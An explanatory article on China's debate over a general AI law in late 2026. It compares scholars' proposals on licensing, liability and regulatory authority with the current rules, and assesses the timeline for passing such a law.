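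The newest proposal is a suggested draft from Zhejiang University, which Caixin covered on 16 October 2026 under a headline about how to draw legal boundaries for AI. In *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开*, Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024), of the university's law school, had proposed a basic law with two branches, one statute on promoting the industry and another on technical standards. Together they would cover risk regulation, industrial policy and standards. The article shows one line of thinking at the university, not what the 2026 draft contains.

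### What a general law could add to Article 20

The table lists the main gaps in Article 20 alongside proposals from version 2.0 of the model law and from two scholars whom Legal Daily interviewed in July 2026. The scholars are Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school.

| Missing from Article 20 | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
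| Risk classes | A list that separates activities needing a licence from all others | Model law 2.0 |
| Duties for companies | A licence for listed activities and registration for the rest | Model law 2.0 |
| Liability | Clear limits on what developers, providers and users each answer for, with better remedies for victims | Zhi |
| Responsible authority | A division of decision-making powers, with set procedures | Dai |

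Requiring a licence would be a significant change, because the Generative AI Measures rely mainly on filing and security assessments. If the negative list included AI systems that control power grids, for example, a developer would need official approval before offering one, while the maker of a poster-design tool would only have to register. Most of today's system would stay in place if the list were short, but a long list could delay many ordinary products.

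Liability rules would help when several companies share responsibility for a product. For example, one company might train a model, a second might adapt it for hospitals, and a doctor might rely on its mistaken advice. The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026 generally make liability depend on fault, but a patient harmed by the advice may not be able to tell who was at fault. A statute could allocate responsibility in advance or require each company to keep records that would show who was at fault.

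Dividing powers among regulators also requires a high-ranking legal text, because ministries cannot expand their own authority. A general law could put one of the existing regulators in charge of AI or specify which body decides when regulators disagree.

### One law, separate rules or a framework

Participants now disagree mainly about when China should pass a general AI law and how much to put in it. Few argue that China should never have one.

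Supporters of an early law want to give the existing rules a common structure. Wang Ruomeng described the goal as the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of an AI legal system, a Chinese expression for the main supports of a building. Hu and Hong argued in 2024 that because the law was already on the State Council's agenda, research should shift from whether to legislate to how to do it. A statute could also do things that the current departmental rules cannot, such as set fines of several million yuan for skipping a security assessment.

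Zhi objects that AI has too many uses for one law to regulate well. A statute that tries to cover them all risks being reduced to empty principles. A strict accuracy rule might suit a tool that reads X-rays but make no sense for one that writes fairy tales, while a rule loose enough for both would give hospitals very little guidance.

Hu and Hong's structure is one reply, since the basic law would leave some of the detail to its branches. The State Council's plan similarly combines comprehensive legislation with separate rules for particular uses. This division makes an early law more workable but leaves less in it. If the hard questions about hospitals and cars go into other texts, the case for a general law depends on what it settles for everyone, such as liability and the powers of regulators.

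Zhi favors what he describes as China's path, with "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) legislation on specific problems first and a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Legislators would meanwhile learn which rules work from court cases, local legislation and regulatory experiments. Before writing a general law, they would also need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing rules perform.

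The September 2026 cases show the weakness of this approach, since neither of the AI companies that neglected their security assessments had to pay a fine. Zhi accepts part of the criticism. He wants some of the existing rules to have a higher legal rank, and he sees serious gaps in the areas of data, intellectual property and liability. But he argues that the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the three data and network laws already provide an overall framework, so China can fill the gaps one by one without leaving AI unregulated in the meantime.

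That answer is persuasive for fines, because the State Council could issue an administrative regulation with AI duties and penalties without a vote in the legislature. Zhi's conditions for a general law are harder to defend, because nobody can measure whether they have been met. AI is changing so quickly that a legislature waiting to understand how it develops could wait indefinitely.

Dai wants legislation to focus on a top-level framework with two layers. The first would guide or require everyone in the AI industry to consider important social values and rights. The second would specify who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Dai also wants firm safety limits, room for companies to experiment, and clear routes to compliance for data, models and applications. He does not say how long the law should be or when it should pass, but his approach would suit a short framework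 law followed by detailed rules.

Such a law risks repeating Article 20 at greater length. "Taking social values into account" is hard to enforce, and companies could satisfy it with a policy document that changes nothing. Dai's second layer is the best reply to this worry. A rule that names the authority responsible for approving a model, and the steps it must follow, can be precise even if the technology changes. Companies would also know immediately whom to ask and how to challenge a decision.

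The difference between Zhi and Dai is easy to miss in English. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines their answers without attributing them. It also describes China as raising its AI rules from the level of "administrative regulations", although Zhi was talking about departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations.

Of the three approaches, a framework law with real powers and procedures would most clearly improve on what China already has. Separate rules can set detailed duties for particular uses, and the State Council can add fines by regulation, but it is much harder to divide authority among ministries through rules that rank below a law. A framework law would still need at least some duties and penalties of its own, or regulators would have clear powers but little to enforce.

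### Where the law stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, China has no general AI law, and the government does not appear to have published an official draft. The texts in circulation are the scholars' proposals.

The legislative plans for 2027 should give the next firm evidence of whether the AI law is close. If it is, the State Council should list it among the bills for submission and name a drafting department, and the Standing Committee should move it from the preparatory list to the bills due for a first reading. The Standing Committee approved its 2026 plan in principle in December 2025, revised it in April and published it in May, so the public may not see the next one until spring.

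Once introduced, an AI bill would still take time to pass. The annex to the March 2026 work report shows that all six new laws the Standing Committee adopted over the previous year went through three readings. The bill on national development plans was read in April, September and December 2025 before going to the full legislature in March 2026. At that pace, an AI bill introduced in April 2027 would have its third reading at the end of that year, shortly before the current Standing Committee's term ends in 2028.
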